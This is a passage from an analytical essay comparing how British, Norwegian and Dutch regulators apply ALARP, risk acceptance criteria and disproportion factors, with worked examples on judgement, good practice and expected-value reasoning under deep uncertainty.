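A binding limit is useful only if regulators trust the calculation they compare with it. Rimington and colleagues, who were advising a Dutch ministry, thought the Dutch might be more inclined to treat a QRA result as an objective fact, comparable with the risk of being struck by lightning. The British regarded it mainly as an artefact of the model and its assumptions, although a QRA could still rank risks and show where a change to a plant would help most. Rimington and colleagues drew this contrast tentatively and called both countries pragmatic. Rimington was also not a disinterested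 observer, having helped to create the British framework.

The Health Council objected to relying on one number for a different reason. Dutch policy aimed to treat people equally by applying the same limit to the same harmful effect, whatever the source. The Council replied that equal treatment applies only to equal cases, and that cases with the same chance of death may still differ in relevant ways, including how far the harm extends in space and time, how uncertain the experts are, and how much society needs the activity. It recommended also considering lost life expectancy and health, annoyance, and damage to nature. It accepted that an official could use a single measure to choose a ventilation filter, but not that a government could use one to decide on a new substance.

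The Council also warned against combining these effects into one score, which it thought would raise more questions than it answered. It cited an experiment in which people chose a route for a power line. They tended to prefer a more expensive route that exposed fewer people when they saw the extra cost per electricity customer, but not when they saw the total. An extra £10 million shared among two million customers is £5 each. Whoever decides how to present the cost can therefore influence the choice without changing the facts. British duty holders who weigh risk against sacrifice without a formula are open to the same influence. The Council's argument supports using several measures, but it does not show that judgement without numbers would be more consistent.

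### Nine companies under one Norwegian rule

Vinnem and colleagues collected documents from nine operators in 2005, including Statoil, Shell and ExxonMobil, and met each of them. The operators' written instructions on risk reduction ranged from a few lines to more than ten pages. One company's shortest instruction was to introduce risk-reducing measures if risk exceeded its acceptance criteria. This omits ALARP's central requirement to reduce risk further where reasonably practicable, even when the criteria are met.

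Some companies had also reversed the burden of proof. They adopted a measure only if somebody proved that its benefit was large enough, although the regulation required them to adopt it unless they could show that its cost was disproportionate to the benefit. Only a couple of the nine companies showed that they followed the rule as written. Some relied mainly on QRA and cost-benefit analysis, often involving only their safety staff. A few others brought in managers and workers, and said they rarely used such calculations. The reviewers thought the narrow, calculation-based approach did not meet the rule's intention. They noted that the results of most QRAs barely change when a platform's firewater system is changed, so an analyst who relied on QRA might see little benefit in improving that system.

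The companies' spending limits also differed. A couple used a guide value of about $20 million per death prevented. Another used broad bands. It would always adopt a measure that cost less than 1 million kroner per death prevented, and would "consider" one that cost between 10 million and 100 million, regarding it as effective if individual risk was high. According to the review, British offshore companies commonly applied a disproportion factor of 6 to HSE's £1 million, which gave a limit of about 70 million kroner per death prevented. A measure that cost 50 million kroner per death prevented would be compulsory under the British convention and within the $20 million guide value, but the company with the bands could decline it if individual risk was low.

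Most of the companies insisted that such figures had little influence on their decisions. The reviewers did not match each company's practice to its hazards, and they were not outsiders, since Vinnem or Terje Aven, who checked the report's quality, had worked for almost all of the companies. Even so, the review is good evidence that companies under the same rule and the same regulator used different methods. Heide observed in 2023 that companies still tended to stop once their calculated risks were within the acceptance criteria.

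### Should the authorities set the criteria?

The regulator commissioned an evaluation from Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (2020), to help it decide whether to give acceptance criteria less weight, change them or abolish them. Abrahamsen and Aven have argued that the authorities should set the criteria instead of the industry. Ersdal draws on the evaluation in a presentation for the regulator, *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, and explains that a weak criterion is the right choice for a business because an accident often costs society more than it costs the company.

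Suppose that a company spends k/f a year to keep the yearly frequency of an accident at f, so halving the frequency doubles the cost. If an accident causes a loss of L, the total of spending and expected loss is

k/f + f × L

which is lowest when f = √(k/L). Let a frequency of 1 in 10,000 cost £25,000 a year. If the company would lose £250 million in an accident, 1 in 10,000 is exactly the frequency it would choose. If society as a whole would lose £1 billion, the best frequency is 1 in 20,000. A company that sets its own limit therefore has no reason to make it as strict as society would want.

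But an acceptance criterion only sets a maximum risk. In the example, halving the frequency costs an extra £25,000 a year and saves society an expected £50,000, so the duty to reduce risk further would require the company to do this even under its own weak limit. The case for letting the authorities set the criteria therefore depends on companies neglecting that duty, as the 2006 review and Heide suggest some do. The authorities would also have to choose a number without knowing each installation's costs, and a single limit would be too strict for some installations and too lenient for others.

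Ersdal considers the opposite approach, regulating without prescribed criteria. The regulator would check how a company looks for improvements and how robust its design is, and companies could still set limits for their own use. The right method would depend on how much experts know. Knowledge is strong if different teams would get the same result from a risk analysis without being told which methods and data to use. For well-understood installations, good practice or numerical criteria can work. For a prototype with little data, an analysis can only offer insight and help to compare alternatives, so the company should rely on caution and robust design.

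A provisional scorecard in the presentation, based on judgement, gives this approach high ratings at every level of knowledge and gives prescribed criteria lower ratings as knowledge weakens. Ersdal doubts that ALARP will work as intended unless the authorities regulate the process behind it, and he thinks most companies would probably carry on much as before under any of the options.

Havtil's *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, a follow-up study, compares four options, ranging from a regime based on general principles to more extensive requirements. Under § 9, operators must still set their own criteria, although Aven and Vinnem argued in 2005 that nobody should.

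### One gas terminal under three regimes

Suppose a company plans an unmanned gas terminal on the coast. Norway's petroleum regulator also covers plants on land, so the terminal could fall under any of the three regimes. The design follows good practice. A quantitative risk assessment predicts one explosion in 10,000 years, which would give each of 20 neighbours a 5% chance of dying, so each neighbour's yearly risk is 5 in a million. An extra shut-off valve would cost £100,000 and make explosions ten times rarer, cutting that yearly risk by 4.5 in a million. Over 20 years, the valve would prevent 0.0018 deaths (20 neighbours × 4.5/1,000,000 × 20 years). If preventing one death is valued at £2 million, that benefit is worth £3,600, and the valve would cost about 28 times as much.

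In Britain the risk is between the two limits, and even a disproportion factor of 10 would require the company to spend only £36,000, so it may decline the valve. Under the Dutch limit of 1 in a million, the company would have to install the valve, find another way of reducing the risk to the neighbours, or build elsewhere, regardless of cost. In Norway the result depends on the company's own criterion for third parties. If it has chosen 1 in a million, it must act whatever the cost. If it has chosen 1 in 100,000, it can go on to the disproportion test and could probably decline the valve.

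| Case | Britain | Norway | Netherlands, 1996 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned terminal | May decline the valve | Must act if its own limit is 1 in a million; probably may decline if it is 1 in 100,000 | Must bring the risk below the limit |
| The explosion would also do £20 million of damage to a nearby harbour | May decline, if only personal safety counts | Ratio of 2.5 even if its own limit is met; no official factor settles it | Must bring the risk below the limit |
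| Ten operators on site, each with a 50% chance of dying in the explosion | Ratio of 4.6; depends on the factor | Ratio of 4.6 even if its own limits are met | Must bring the risk below the limit |
| Unmanned terminal, explosion ten times less likely | May decline | Meets either limit; probably may decline | Meets the limit; cost now counts, so probably may decline |

HSE counts workers and neighbours together when it considers accidents that kill many people, so the operators affect the British result. In 2003 the Dutch had not yet decided whether to include workers. Rimington and colleagues reported that the risk to workers dominated most British analyses of major hazards, so leaving workers out could hide most of a measure's benefit.

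In the last case, the neighbours' risk is ten times lower, a difference no larger than the error HSE expects in such estimates. This difference changes the company's duty under the Dutch limit, and in Norway if the company has chosen the same limit. It does not change the duty in Britain, because the risk at this terminal is far below HSE's upper limit. But if such valves were already good practice at British terminals, HSE would require one even at a ratio of 28.

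### What three countries can show

Britain's formal risk limits are much looser than those elsewhere in Europe. A review by the Danish EPA (2009) found that European practice had converged on limiting the risk of death for members of the public to about 1 in a million a year. For accidents that kill one person, the frequency limit was 1 in 1,000 a year, and it became a hundred times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths. At 50 deaths, the limit is therefore 1 in 2.5 million a year, compared with HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000.

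Yet Ale found that Britain and the Netherlands ended up with very similar land use and levels of risk, which surprised him because their law and history differ so much. A country with a more lenient limit is therefore not necessarily more dangerous, though the limit may still have an effect that other differences cancel out. Rimington and colleagues noted that after decades of strict control, many hazardous British plants were fairly far from housing. If British planners would never have allowed 20 people to live so close to the gas terminal, HSE's more lenient limit would make no difference in that case.

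There are only three countries, and they differ in hazards, geography, law and enforcement all at once, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributes to safety. The comparison can refute a general claim, such as that only binding limits can keep risk low, but it cannot show which regime prevents the most deaths. Following one country over time has a similar problem. After 40 years of acceptance criteria on the Norwegian shelf, Haugen (2021), in *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia*, asked whether they had made it safer. He said that safety had improved greatly, but that so much else had changed that scientific methods could not isolate the criteria's effect.

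The nine Norwegian operators are a better-controlled comparison because they shared a rule and a regulator, though they faced different hazards. Several of them, including BP and Shell, also worked in British waters, and comparing one company's decisions in both countries would hold its culture constant. Vinnem and colleagues tried to summarise British operators' experience but gave up because they could not find a representative account. A cleaner test would be to give inspectors in all three countries the same terminal design and QRA and ask each what the company must do. Because the hazard would be the same, any differences in their answers would come from the rules and the people applying them.

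## Regulators' experience and the defence of judgment

The administrators who built the British system never claimed that ALARP was precise. Rimington and colleagues list its "indeterminacy" as a known characteristic and write that decisions are often "judgemental rather than determined by some precise rule or criterion". Rimington is a former Director General of HSE, so this is close to an official defence. HSE is more guarded, calling the rule's flexibility a great advantage that "has its drawbacks, too", because duty holders and inspectors must use judgement to decide whether a risk is ALARP.

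### Why the law left room for judgement

Before 1974, British safety law consisted of detailed rules, each written in response to a particular hazard. A committee under Lord Robens reported in 1972 that apathy was the main cause of accidents, and that too much law was a major cause of the apathy. It recommended that the law set goals and leave the methods to industry.

A fixed rule can fit varied cases badly. Suppose a regulation required every offshore platform to house its crew on a separate structure. This would cost as much for a platform with two years of production left as for one with 25, but the crew would benefit for less than a tenth as long. An operator that complied would also have no legal reason to look for anything better. Rimington and colleagues argue that ALARP avoids this by pushing risk down even below the legal limits. They report that by 2003, British radiation workers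 almost never received more than 5 mSv a year, a quarter of the limit.

This is a good argument against fixed precautions and fixed limits, but not against a fixed disproportion factor. With a factor of 5 for every case, required spending would still depend on how many people were at risk and for how long, and a device that had been too expensive to require could become required if its price fell. The better reason for leaving the factor open is that QRA estimates can be up to ten times too high or too low. Rimington and colleagues therefore want numbers to inform decisions but not determine them. If a calculated ratio of 5 could really be anything from 0.5 to 50, a rule that treats 4.9 and 5.1 differently is more precise than the estimates justify. But an inspector who relies on judgement faces the same uncertainty.

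Rimington and colleagues also suggest that the exact factor seldom matters, because the cost of extra safety usually reaches a "cliff-edge" where it rises steeply. Suppose the available measures have cost-benefit ratios of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 30 and 80. With any factor from 1 to just under 30, the duty-holder must take the first three measures but not the other two. They give no data for this claim. The graph of railway schemes fits it, since few schemes cost between £2 million and £10 million per life, but the pipeline operators' illustrative ratios of 3.4, 4.1 and 10.1 do not.

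### Thirty years of experience

SFAIRP at first met considerable opposition from industry and inspectors. They feared that the courts could not apply a goal as easily as a specific rule, that regulations would be cumbersome to draft, and that HSE would depend too heavily on industry to write the supporting codes. According to Rimington and colleagues, none of these difficulties proved significant. After 20 years, a review with industry endorsed the system, and HSE's decisions rarely failed in court or at a public inquiry.

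This testimony comes from people with an interest in the result, and nobody has run the same industries under fixed rules for comparison. HSE may have lost few cases because it decided well, or because companies preferred paying to arguing, as the UK government's nuclear review found they often do.

Rimington and colleagues also report that the rate of fatal injuries to British employees had halved since the mid-1970s, to 1.4 per 100,000, and was at least two or three times lower than in France, Germany, Italy or Spain. But a national rate can fall without any workplace becoming safer. If a tenth of employees have jobs with a death rate of 20 per 100,000 and the rest have a rate of 1, the average is 2.9. If the dangerous jobs shrink to 3% of the total, the average falls to about 1.6. Rimington and colleagues concede that the Dutch rate was much closer to Britain's, so low death rates were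 not unique to Britain.

### Good practice instead of a factor

For most decisions, recognised good practice replaces a disproportion factor. According to HSE's circular on major hazards, a duty holder whose good practice fully meets the ALARP requirements need not weigh cost and risk explicitly. A company that prefers another method must show that the method controls the risk at least as well. The company cannot argue that good practice is too expensive, because accepted good practice is, in Rimington and colleagues' words, "almost by definition" reasonably practicable.

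An employer has to follow its industry's good practice whatever its accident record, so an inspector can reject some bad arguments without calculating the risk. For example, an employer with 100 workers may claim that 20 years without a death show its risk is below the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, so it needs no improvements. But even at exactly that limit, the chance of no deaths in 2,000 worker-years is 0.999^2,000, or about 14%.

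HSE's checklist for nuclear inspectors, which Rimington and colleagues reproduce, narrows the choice further. The practice must be relevant, up to date and more than a minimum requirement, and where several practices apply, the company must follow the most stringent. Inspectors applying the same standard have much less to disagree about than they would if they were applying a ratio of 5.

Good practice still rests on a judgement, because someone had to weigh risk against cost when HSE recognised the standard. If committees in different industries weighed them differently, the results will be inconsistent even when inspectors apply every standard perfectly. Good practice is therefore a better defence against the charge of vagueness than against the charge of inconsistency between industries.

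Relying on good practice also takes away some of the flexibility that defenders of judgment praise. The nuclear review for the UK government says that companies and regulators apply good practice so rigidly that they stifle innovation, and that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet. In 2006, for example, regulators lowered the dose targets for nuclear sites to reflect a fall in the industry's average doses. If companies reduce doses voluntarily and the regulator then turns the result into a target, the standard can tighten without anyone weighing the last reduction against its cost. The target for people outside a site is now 0.02 mSv a year, while the average person in the UK receives about 2.7 mSv, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures.

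The Office for Nuclear Regulation has since published a policy on how inspectors should use good practice. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the policy stresses that good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. This gives inspectors more freedom to accept unusual designs and to disagree about them.

### The conditions attached to the defence

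Rimington and colleagues defend judgement only where the regulator is technically competent enough to argue with industry's engineers and works under laws that encourage discretion. Its judgements must be transparent and open to peer review. Decisions may depend on agreement between "consenting and mutually respecting parties", and published guidance must keep inspectors' approach fairly standard. HSE recruited many of its specialists from industry, and a commission that included industry representatives supervised its work.

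The North Sea is one of the authors' best examples. Even after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, oil companies believed their platforms were good enough. HSE made them estimate the risks numerically, and the results showed that workers on some older platforms faced risks far above the upper limit. HSE could then insist on expensive measures such as separate accommodation. A competent regulator obtained the estimates, but the numerical limit made them hard to argue with.

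Some of these conditions now seem to be missing in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) reported in its interim findings that the way people interpret "reasonably practicable" fosters risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge and debate. The government has since issued nine principles for applying ALARP at nuclear sites. According to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*, they include mutual understanding, early and regular engagement, and clarity from regulators about their guidance. These closely resemble the 2003 conditions, and the government would have little reason to ask for them if they were already in place.

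The taskforce's final report also recommends changing the law. As Nail quotes it, the test should be what is "proportionate" after a "multi-faceted consideration of the level of risk", not whether a measure is grossly disproportionate. This would probably reduce what companies must spend, but deciding what is "proportionate" requires as much judgement as deciding what is "grossly disproportionate".

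### When the experts could not agree

Rimington and colleagues describe one case in which HSE could not get its own experts to agree. A company planned a new gas platform without a separate accommodation module. Some of HSE's technical assessors objected that this was inherently less safe than the two-structure designs used elsewhere and no longer counted as good practice. They also thought the risk estimates for some of the protective equipment were defective.

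The inspectors who would enforce the safety case had the final say, not the assessors. The inspectors also considered the company's management, the platform's intended lifetime, their confidence in the operator, and whether the risk justified any large extra cost. They accepted the design subject to conditions, although two assessors still dissented. Rimington and colleagues think a deadline may have influenced the decision. The dissenters reportedly suggested that the company had too much influence over HSE, which HSE vigorously denied.

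The case shows a weakness in relying on good practice. The experts disagreed about what good practice was, and no disproportion factor could have settled their disagreement.

Monitoring at the Trawsfynydd nuclear power station in Wales in 1992 gave equivocal results about the strength of the pressure vessel, which nobody could inspect directly. HSE's experts would allow the station to run only under conditions that made it uneconomic, while national experts whom HSE consulted thought the safety margins easily adequate. The station closed in 1993, and a later physical examination showed that the national experts had been right. Closure may still have been right on the evidence available in 1992, but the case shows that a decision can depend heavily on which experts the regulator follows.

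The two decisions are not strictly inconsistent, since a nuclear accident could do far more harm. Rimington and colleagues say that strong and consistent expert opposition almost always wins when the consequences could be considerable. On that principle, two dissenters at the gas platform may have been too few, but there is no published test for how many are enough.

Rimington and colleagues are more confident about automatic train protection. In 1994 Railtrack argued against fitting the system nationwide, valuing each death prevented at £2.8 million. HSE declined to name a figure, but accepted that the system would not be worth its cost even at a much higher value. Rimington and colleagues conclude that ALARP permits sensible decisions without agreed valuations. Evans later put the cost at £14.1 million per death prevented, which makes this conclusion less certain. That cost is about 5 times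 Railtrack's value, so a disproportion factor of 10 would have required the system. The decision therefore depended on the factor, unless the risk to passengers was low enough to justify one below 5.

### Whether outsiders can check

HSE's guidance for its staff aims to make decisions consistent and transparent without replacing inspectors' professional judgement. HSE also has an Enforcement Management Model to support consistent enforcement decisions. After the dispute over the gas platform, its offshore division published its internal procedures for assessing safety cases. An outsider could then check whether inspectors had followed the procedures, but not whether another team would have accepted the same platform.

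That gap matters because a defender of judgement can always explain two different answers by saying that the cases differed. Outsiders can test this only if they can see the reasons for both decisions. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce publishes Interim Report on UK nuclear regulatory system*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the taskforce heard complaints that standards vary both within and between regulators. Some of those complaining presumably wanted lighter regulation, so their testimony is no more disinterested than HSE's. HSE could produce better evidence by giving several teams the same safety case without letting them confer, and publishing how often they agreed.

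### Fixed limits and old structures

Fixed limits are easier to check, but governments may abandon them when they become expensive. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2021), in *Living with Legacy Risk*, compare fixed standards, ALARP and case-by-case discussion as ways of handling old structures that turn out to be more dangerous than expected. Their Dutch examples include Groningen, where gas extraction began to cause earthquakes in 1986 in an area with some 200,000 houses. The Dutch limit for industrial risk was 1 in a million a year, but meeting it would have meant demolishing and rebuilding houses. The government considered this too intrusive and too expensive, and eventually applied the flood limit of 1 in 100,000 instead.

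The Dutch thus relaxed a supposedly fixed rule by a factor of ten because of cost, which supports the British view that somebody always weighs cost in the end. But anyone could see that the standard had changed and by how much. Ale and colleagues write that under ALARP the status of numerical limits is vague and that the parties can renegotiate a decision after making it. They find the outcome highly unpredictable for both industry and the public. Melchers's complaint about negotiated limits therefore applies to individual decisions too.

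ALARP also works best on risks that somebody can change. A chemical plant replaces its equipment every few years and can improve it each time. A dam, however, may stand for a century, and strengthening it can cost so much that the owner can truthfully say nothing more is practicable. Ale and colleagues call ALARP "convenient" for such risks because it lets the owner treat past decisions as settled.

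They conclude that the only solution for persistent cases is thorough discussion with everyone affected until they agree. This needs trust, which is easily lost. In disputes about expanding the airport near Amsterdam, residents repeatedly discovered that the authorities had agreed to the expansion before consulting them. Discussion may also produce different answers for two identical dams if one has more determined neighbours, so it does not remove inconsistency. Rimington advised Hartford on the paper's account of ALARP, so the paper is not an independent check on the 2003 report, although its criticisms are more credible because they come from people close to him.

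### Where no good practice exists

The defence is weakest for new technologies and complex plants, where good practice may be insufficient and the decision again depends on the unsettled factor. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* says that good practice for each component is not enough for a complex plant, because joining systems may create new risks. HSE's circular adds that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public.

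Practice borrowed from elsewhere can also mislead. From about 1985, the British coal industry considered replacing fixed roof supports with bolts, which had proved very reliable in Australia and the United States. Rimington and colleagues report that in one or two places the assessors overlooked that this record came from tunnels with physical support on both sides. In 1993, at Bilsthorpe Colliery, a huge bolted block of roof fell into a passage with support on only one side.

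The Channel Tunnel was new in a different way. ALARP led to better fire precautions there, including specially protected coaches for lorry drivers, but the assessors had judged it not credible that a train would enter the tunnel already on fire. When one did, an automatic system stopped it inside. Everyone escaped, which Rimington and colleagues attribute partly to the ALARP improvements.

They note that any regime might have made such mistakes. Peer review might have prevented the first mistake, since the condition on roof bolting was known and a well-informed reviewer could have pointed it out. It would have helped less in the tunnel case if the reviewers had also thought that a burning train was not a credible event.

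## Expected-value reasoning when risk estimates are deeply uncertain

Where good practice does not settle a case, the decision depends more on the quantified test, often when estimates of accident probability are least reliable. Experts may disagree about the probability or about the model used to estimate it, which is known as deep uncertainty. The test C ≤ F × N × V takes a single value of N, the number of deaths prevented. An analyst with a range of possible values has to reduce it to one number, usually the mean, which weights each value by its probability.

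### Mean, median and range

The £1 million measure lowers the frequency of an accident that kills ten people by 1 in 2,000 a year. Suppose this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so the true reduction lies between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200 a year. Over 20 years the measure would then prevent between 0.01 and 1 deaths. At a VPF of £2 million, the benefit would be between £20,000 and £2 million, and the ratio of cost to benefit between 50 and 0.5.

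To calculate a mean, the analyst must decide how likely each part of the range is. Suppose every order of magnitude is equally likely. The median reduction is then 1 in 2,000, which gives a ratio of 5. The mean is higher because the possible errors are lopsided. If the true reduction is ten times the median, the measure prevents 0.9 more deaths than the median suggests, but if it is a tenth of the median, the measure prevents only 0.09 fewer. For a range of a factor k either way,

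mean = median × (k − 1/k) / (2 ln k)

With k equal to 10, the mean is 2.15 times the median. The measure then prevents 0.215 deaths on average, the benefit is £430,000, and the ratio is about 2.3. At a disproportion factor of 3, the operator must install the measure if the analyst uses the mean but may decline it if the analyst uses the median.

An analyst could also calculate a ratio for each possible frequency and average the ratios, which gives 10.7. Averaging them is a mistake if the aim is to compare the cost with the expected benefit, but it would excuse the operator even at a factor of 10.

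The mean also depends on whether every order of magnitude in the range is assumed to be equally likely, or every frequency. If every frequency is equally likely, the mean is about five times 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.99, and the measure passes even an ordinary CBA. Someone who knows only the two ends of the range has no obvious reason to prefer either assumption.

If every order of magnitude is equally likely, widening the range raises the mean but leaves the median alone:

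| Uncertainty either way | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 5 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Factor of 10 | 5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Factor of 30 | 5 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Factor of 100 | 5 | 0.46 | 10.9 |

Greater uncertainty about the risk strengthens the case for installing the measure. Using the mean may even determine whether the operator can cite cost as a reason not to install it, because the mean estimate of accident frequency without the measure is at least 1 in 930 a year, just above the limit of 1 in 1,000 for accidents killing ten or more.

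### The knowledge behind an expected value

Economists justify using the mean by expected utility theory, which *Towards principles and standards for the benefit-cost analysis of safety* describes as the foundation for the economic analysis of public safety. Under this theory, a well-established 1% chance of an accident is equivalent, for the people nearby, to a chance that is equally likely to be zero or 2%, so they have no reason to pay more for protection in the second case.

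Aven, in *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, calls it a myth that cost-benefit analysis (CBA) can verify ALARP. He regards gross disproportion as a way to give strong weight to uncertainty, which expected-value calculations largely leave out. However, Abrahamsen, Abrahamsen and colleagues (2018), in *Using the ALARP principle for safety management in the energy production sector*, note that safety managers widely use ALARP with the support of CBA.

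Aven points out that the expected number of deaths may be only 0.01 even though an accident could kill millions. If the only possible accident would kill a million people, its probability would then be 1 in 100 million. A 1 in 100 chance of a single death has the same expected value. At a factor of 10, the test would require spending up to £200,000 to eliminate either risk.

His other objection concerns the evidence for the probability. He treats a probability as an assessor's judgement, which depends on what the assessor knows and assumes. In one of his examples, maintenance staff on an offshore installation put the chance of a leak at 10%, using past data and assuming that a new maintenance programme will work. The 10% does not reflect the operations managers' worry that changes in the oil and water from the well will corrode the equipment. In another, an analyst in the 1970s puts the chance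 that a diver will develop health problems at 1%, because there is little sign of harm. The 1% alone did not show how little anyone understood the effects of the work, and many divers later became seriously ill.

Using a wider range of probabilities when the evidence is weak, as an economist might recommend, leaves two difficulties. Aven argues that analysts usually assign distributions to only a few parameters, so their ranges cover only part of the uncertainty. Analysts also cannot tell from weak evidence which range is right, yet in the table, widening the range from a factor of 30 to a factor of 100 lowers the ratio from 1.1 to 0.46.

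Aven also doubts that adjusting the discount rate or the uncertain payments can repair CBA, because he finds such adjustments rather arbitrary. Raising the discount rate for uncertain returns, as investors do, could make a safety measure look worse. At a rate of 10%, 20 yearly benefits of £10,000 are worth £85,000 instead of £200,000, which raises the ratio of cost to benefit for the £1 million measure from 5 to almost 12.

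He proposes describing risk in broad categories, together with the uncertainties that could make the outcome differ greatly from the prediction. Langdalen describes a related approach, in which the analyst also rates the strength of the knowledge behind each probability. Under Aven's layered version of ALARP, as Langdalen sets it out, the company adopts a measure if the crude analysis shows that it is cheap, or if the detailed analysis, usually a CBA, shows that its expected benefit exceeds its cost. If the measure fails both tests, assessors use a checklist that includes whether it makes risk easier to manage and whether it uses the best available technology. The £1 million measure would go to the checklist, since its ratio is above 1 at both the median and the mean. A failed CBA would therefore never be enough on its own to excuse the operator from adopting a measure.

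For some hazards, Aven and Langdalen would accept minimum requirements without any calculation. Langdalen's example is a rule requiring an offshore rig to be able to evacuate everyone by lifeboat even if one lifeboat station is lost. He thinks the rule should hold even if a cost-benefit analysis put the net loss from the extra boats at 5 million kroner. When there are many similar cases, the possible losses are modest and knowledge is strong, he sees little reason not to use expected values. In a University of Stavanger (2025) podcast, one speaker suggests that lay people sometimes judge risks differently from experts because lay people include uncertainties that the experts leave out.

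Aven's objection is convincing as a demand for better information about estimates, but it is incomplete as a guide to spending, because someone still has to decide how much more to spend when knowledge is weak. Expected utility theory can account for one effect of weak knowledge, which is that errors shared across many projects do not cancel out. Langdalen notes that a company's standard procedures can cause such errors.

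### Losses with heavy tails

The number of deaths in an accident may be as uncertain as its frequency. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if very large losses are rare but still frequent enough to account for most of the average.

Suppose that an accident at the plant with the £1 million measure usually kills ten people but has a small chance of spreading to a town and killing 10,000. The measure's cost-benefit ratio then depends mainly on that chance:

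| Chance that an accident reaches the town | Average deaths per accident | Cost-benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 110 | 0.45 |

Past accidents will rarely show which row is right. If each accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the town, there is a 95% probability that none of 50 recorded accidents did. An analyst who averages a record with no such accident will find ten deaths per accident and a ratio of 5, although the true ratio is 2.5.

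Some distributions have no finite mean unless the analyst sets a maximum loss. Suppose the chance of an accident killing more than n people is 1/√n. If the analyst assumes no accident can kill more than M people, the average death toll is 2√M − 1. A maximum of 1,000 gives an average of 62, and a maximum of a million gives 1,999. The expected benefit therefore changes by a factor of 32 depending on the assumed worst accident, which nobody has observed. More generally, if the chance is (1/n)^α, the mean is infinite without a maximum whenever α is 1 or less. If α is slightly above 1, the mean is finite, but even a long record may give a poor estimate of it.

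The median avoids this sensitivity only because it leaves out the disasters, so it doesn't solve the problem. Using the mean makes the result depend heavily on whoever estimates the tail.

### Remedies applied to the same measure

Several methods could deal with an uncertain frequency. Suppose again that the £1 million measure reduces the frequency by an amount known to within a factor of ten, with every order of magnitude equally likely, and that the disproportion factor is 3.

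An analyst can use an upper-bound estimate of the risk reduction. At 1 in 200 a year, the ratio is 0.5, so the operator must install the measure. A less extreme estimate, which the true figure has only a 10% chance of exceeding, gives a ratio of 0.8, so the measure is still required. Such estimates can become far too high when multiplied together. If a QRA has three independent inputs and each has a 10% chance of being more than three times its median, multiplying the three upper estimates gives 27 times the central result. If the errors are lognormal, the true result has only about a 1.3% chance of being higher than that.

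The regulator can instead keep the median estimate and raise the disproportion factor from 3 to 10, which makes the measure compulsory at its ratio of 5. If the aim is to match the mean, the table of ranges suggests multiplying the disproportion factor by 1.2 when the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3, and by about 2.1 when it is uncertain by a factor of 10. Even the larger adjustment raises the disproportion factor only from 3 to about 6.4.

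If nobody can defend a particular distribution, the analyst can report the range of ratios, from 0.5 to 50, without weighting it. The range gives no verdict without a decision rule. Because British law puts the burden of proof on the duty holder, the regulator could adopt a rule that lets the operator refuse the measure only if the ratio exceeds the factor across the whole range. The operator would then have to install the measure. But if the uncertainty were a factor of 100 either way, the same rule would require the operator to spend up to £60 million on a measure whose median benefit is £200,000.

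Another rule is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller, counting each pound of benefit as £3. Installing the measure could waste at most £940,000, while refusing it could forgo up to £5 million, so under this rule the operator should install it.

In a robustness test, the analyst changes the inputs to see whether the verdict changes. HSE's margin of 3 already makes a refusal at a ratio of 5 unconvincing. With an uncertainty of a factor of ten, the ratio would need to be above 30. An HSE draft published by UKOPA (2025) says that the more robust a CBA's results are, the more suitable it is for ALARP decisions. This test shows that the operator has not justified a refusal, but it does not establish that installing the measure is right. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, concludes that only a well-reasoned argument can make the legal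 case, partly because of the limits of predictive methods. In this example, someone would still have to argue whether £1 million is too much.

The operator could also pay for more information before deciding. If each pound of benefit counts as £3, installing the measure now brings an expected net gain of £290,000. An operator who knew the true risk reduction would install the measure only if the reduction was at least 1 in 1,200 a year, and there is a 39% chance that it is. Across all possible reductions, that operator's average net gain would be £697,000. Learning the true figure is therefore worth up to £407,000.

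Few studies could resolve the uncertainty, however. Even if the accident frequency is 1 in 200 a year, there is a 90% chance of seeing no accident in 20 years. Testing individual components may reveal more than waiting for accidents, but the people nearby remain at risk while the operator investigates.

| Method | Ratio or value | Verdict at a basic factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | May decline |
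| Mean | 2.3 | Must install |
| Upper bound | 0.5 | Must install |
| Median, with the factor raised to 10 | 5 | Must install |
| Unweighted range | 0.5 to 50 | Must install if the operator has to prove its case across the range |
| Robustness test | 5, but not robust | Refusal not justified; no positive verdict |
| Information first | Up to £407,000 | Postpone if a useful study costs less |
| Layered approach | Above 1 at both the median and the mean | Depends on the checklist |

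Most of the methods support installing the measure, but their results are not independent. Using an upper-bound estimate and requiring proof across the whole range of estimates both depend on the upper end of that range.

### Counting caution twice

Allowing for the same uncertainty in both a cautious estimate and a larger factor makes a large difference to the spending limit for the £1 million measure. Suppose the regulator uses a factor of 3 to express a preference for safety and the expected benefit to account for uncertainty. The operator must then spend up to £1.29 million on the measure. To reach the same limit, the regulator would need a factor of 6.4 with the median estimate but only 0.64 with the upper bound, so even a factor of 1 would be too high with the upper bound.

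Combining the upper-bound estimate with a factor of 10 would require the operator to spend up to £20 million, more than 15 times the limit the regulator intended. Applying the same factor to the mean estimate would require £4.3 million, so the upper bound raises the requirement almost fivefold.

HSE's major-hazards circular comes close to this combination at the upper limit. HSE could defend it by treating the whole factor as a preference for safety and none of it as an allowance for imprecise estimates. The draft checklist that UKOPA (2025) published avoids the problem because its margin does not apply to extreme values.

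A regulator that wants to avoid double counting could ask for unbiased estimates and put all the caution into the disproportion factor. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, already wants cost estimates that are neither overly conservative nor overly optimistic. A factor above 1 could still serve other purposes, such as discouraging exaggerated cost estimates, as Jones-Lee and Aven suggest.

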